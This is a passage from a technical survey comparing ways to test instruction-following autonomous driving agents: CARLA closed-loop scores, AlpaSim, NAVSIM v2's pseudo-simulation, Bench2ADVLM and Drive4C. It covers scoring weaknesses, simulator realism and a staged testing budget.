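Wang, Jiang and colleagues collected the results in the first two rows, and the last row comes from Aghajanzadeh and colleagues. Different groups ran the tests, so the rules may not explain every difference. But VAD's lead in the last row is much larger than the usual variation between averages over 220 routes.

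The driving score can even reward the wrong decision. In the runs where Bulat and colleagues' gap was too narrow for the car, SimLingo never stopped and hit the parked cars every time, yet it averaged 52.2. The three agents that stopped in all of these runs averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. Pushing through earned more in route completion than it lost in penalties. (BridgeDrive also pushed through every time and averaged only 36.1, so the reward isn't automatic.)

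Instruction scores have the same weakness. LMDrive had the highest individual success in CARLA under Language2Drive's strict rules. Under the looser, task-specific rules that You et al. also apply, SimLingo comes first at 48.70, LMDrive drops to third, and SimLingo's paired success rises from 1.04 to 35.94. The looser scores help separate a wrong choice from poor driving only if no single path can satisfy both opposed instructions. Testers should settle both sets of rules before seeing any results.

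### Unrealistic traffic and images

Simulated traffic can go wrong before the agent reaches it. Bulat and colleagues had to exclude one scenario because the oncoming cars appeared 0.45 seconds apart and collided with each other in every run. An agent that hesitated there might have looked as though it had misread "turn left".

CARLA's computer-generated images also look different from real streets. An agent trained on real recordings may fail to recognise a simulated petrol station and choose the wrong exit, even if it understands the instruction. AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source driving simulator, reduces this problem by reconstructing scenes from recorded drives. It generates new camera images from the car's current position at each step (*OpenLongTail*, 2026). NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* reports more than 900 reconstructed scenes.

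AlpaSim's realistic images come from reconstructions that, according to *Argus* (2026), are accurate only near the recorded path, so AlpaSim keeps the car within four metres of it on either side. Scenes in AlpaSim's 2026 challenge last about 20 seconds on one track and 5.5 seconds on the other. If the recorded driver turned left with a radius of ten metres, a car that went straight on would leave the permitted area after about ten metres. AlpaSim can show the start of a missed turn but not what follows, so it is better suited to testing opposed instructions about speed or small changes of position.

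Other road users are less realistic than the images. *Lao Siji* (2026) notes that they repeat their recorded movements on the track with 20-second scenes. If the agent stops to work out an ambiguous instruction, the car behind may drive into it because the original driver never stopped.

Two checks can catch some of these problems. The first changes only the image generator and keeps the traffic, physics and starting state fixed, as *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) does in AlpaSim. If the car then chooses a different exit, the images affected its decision. The second runs the recorded human drive through the scoring program. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) reports that some scenes originally produced violations even for a car on the recorded path. In October 2026 the organisers also corrected false reports of cars leaving the permitted area and rescored every existing entry.

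### Cheaper and more realistic alternatives

| Test | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| *Bench2ADVLM* | A wrong decision in the model's text, and the driving that follows | Whether an opposed instruction would change the decision |
| Drive4C | Weak understanding of space, time or physics, and failure to carry out an instruction | Whether a success is just the agent's default |
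| NAVSIM v2 | Poor recovery from small errors of position | Anything on the wrong road |
| AlpaSim | Wrong speed or position, and the start of a wrong turn, in realistic images | The later consequences of a wrong turn |

*Bench2ADVLM* also works with small wheeled robots, which move for half a second, send back a new image and wait for the next command. On one robot, OmniDrive averaged 82% on five short routes and DriveLM averaged 46%. The task was lane following, so these runs test the connection between text and movement rather than whether the models read instructions correctly.

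*Drive4C* (Sohn, Dillitzer and colleagues, 2025) tests a model first with questions and then by having it drive on instructions, and scores four abilities separately. Leading models did well at recognising what was in a scene and anticipating what would happen, but struggled with spatial, temporal and physical understanding. These results could help explain a misreading, since "the second exit" depends on spatial understanding and "after the van passes" on timing. A comparison of benchmarks by You and colleagues lists Drive4C as having neither matched scenes nor paraphrases.

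NAVSIM v2 tests recovery without running a simulator step by step. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe how it works:

1. The model plans four seconds of driving from a recorded view, and the program scores the plan and calculates where the car would end up.
2. The model plans again from several artificial views, prepared in advance, around the place the recorded driver had reached after four seconds. They lie up to two metres to either side, at intervals of half a metre.
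3. The program scores these plans and gives more weight to views close to where the first plan ended.
4. It multiplies the weighted average by the score for the first plan.

For 83 planners, this score explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best method that used only the first view. It needed about a sixth as many interactions with the environment. These planners worked from maps and exact object positions, so the result doesn't show how well the artificial images work.

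The method can't show what happens after a model misses a turn. If the recorded driver turned left, all the later views are near that driver's position and face within about 20 degrees of the driver's direction. A model that planned to go straight on therefore gets its next views from the left-hand road. In effect, the test returns the car to its route, so it leaves out the consequences that the restoration experiment measures.

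### From static questions to full routes

Closed-loop testing takes a lot of computing time. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) notes that CARLA tends to run slower than real time and needs powerful hardware. A test with 40 scenes, two instructions, three wordings and five repeats requires 1,200 rollouts. That is 10 hours of simulated driving if each rollout lasts 30 seconds, or 100 hours if each lasts five minutes, not counting any restoration branches.

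It makes sense to start with static questions about many junctions, each asked with both opposed instructions and in several wordings. The answers quickly show which sentences the model misunderstands and in which pictures it can't find the exit. A poor result shouldn't rule out an agent whose planner doesn't depend on its text answers.

Short rollouts should come next and take most of the budget. They show whether the instruction changes the driving, and they need to last only from the instruction until the manoeuvre is complete. AlpaSim can repeat the speed and position tests with more realistic images, but tests of opposed turns need a simulator that includes both roads.

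Full routes are worth running once an agent follows both instructions in a reasonable share of the short rollouts. Until then, a long route mostly measures where the agent's default behaviour stops matching the directions. For agents that pass, the tester can take wordings that caused errors in the short rollouts, place them early and late on routes of different lengths, and run the restoration branches from the wrong turns that result.
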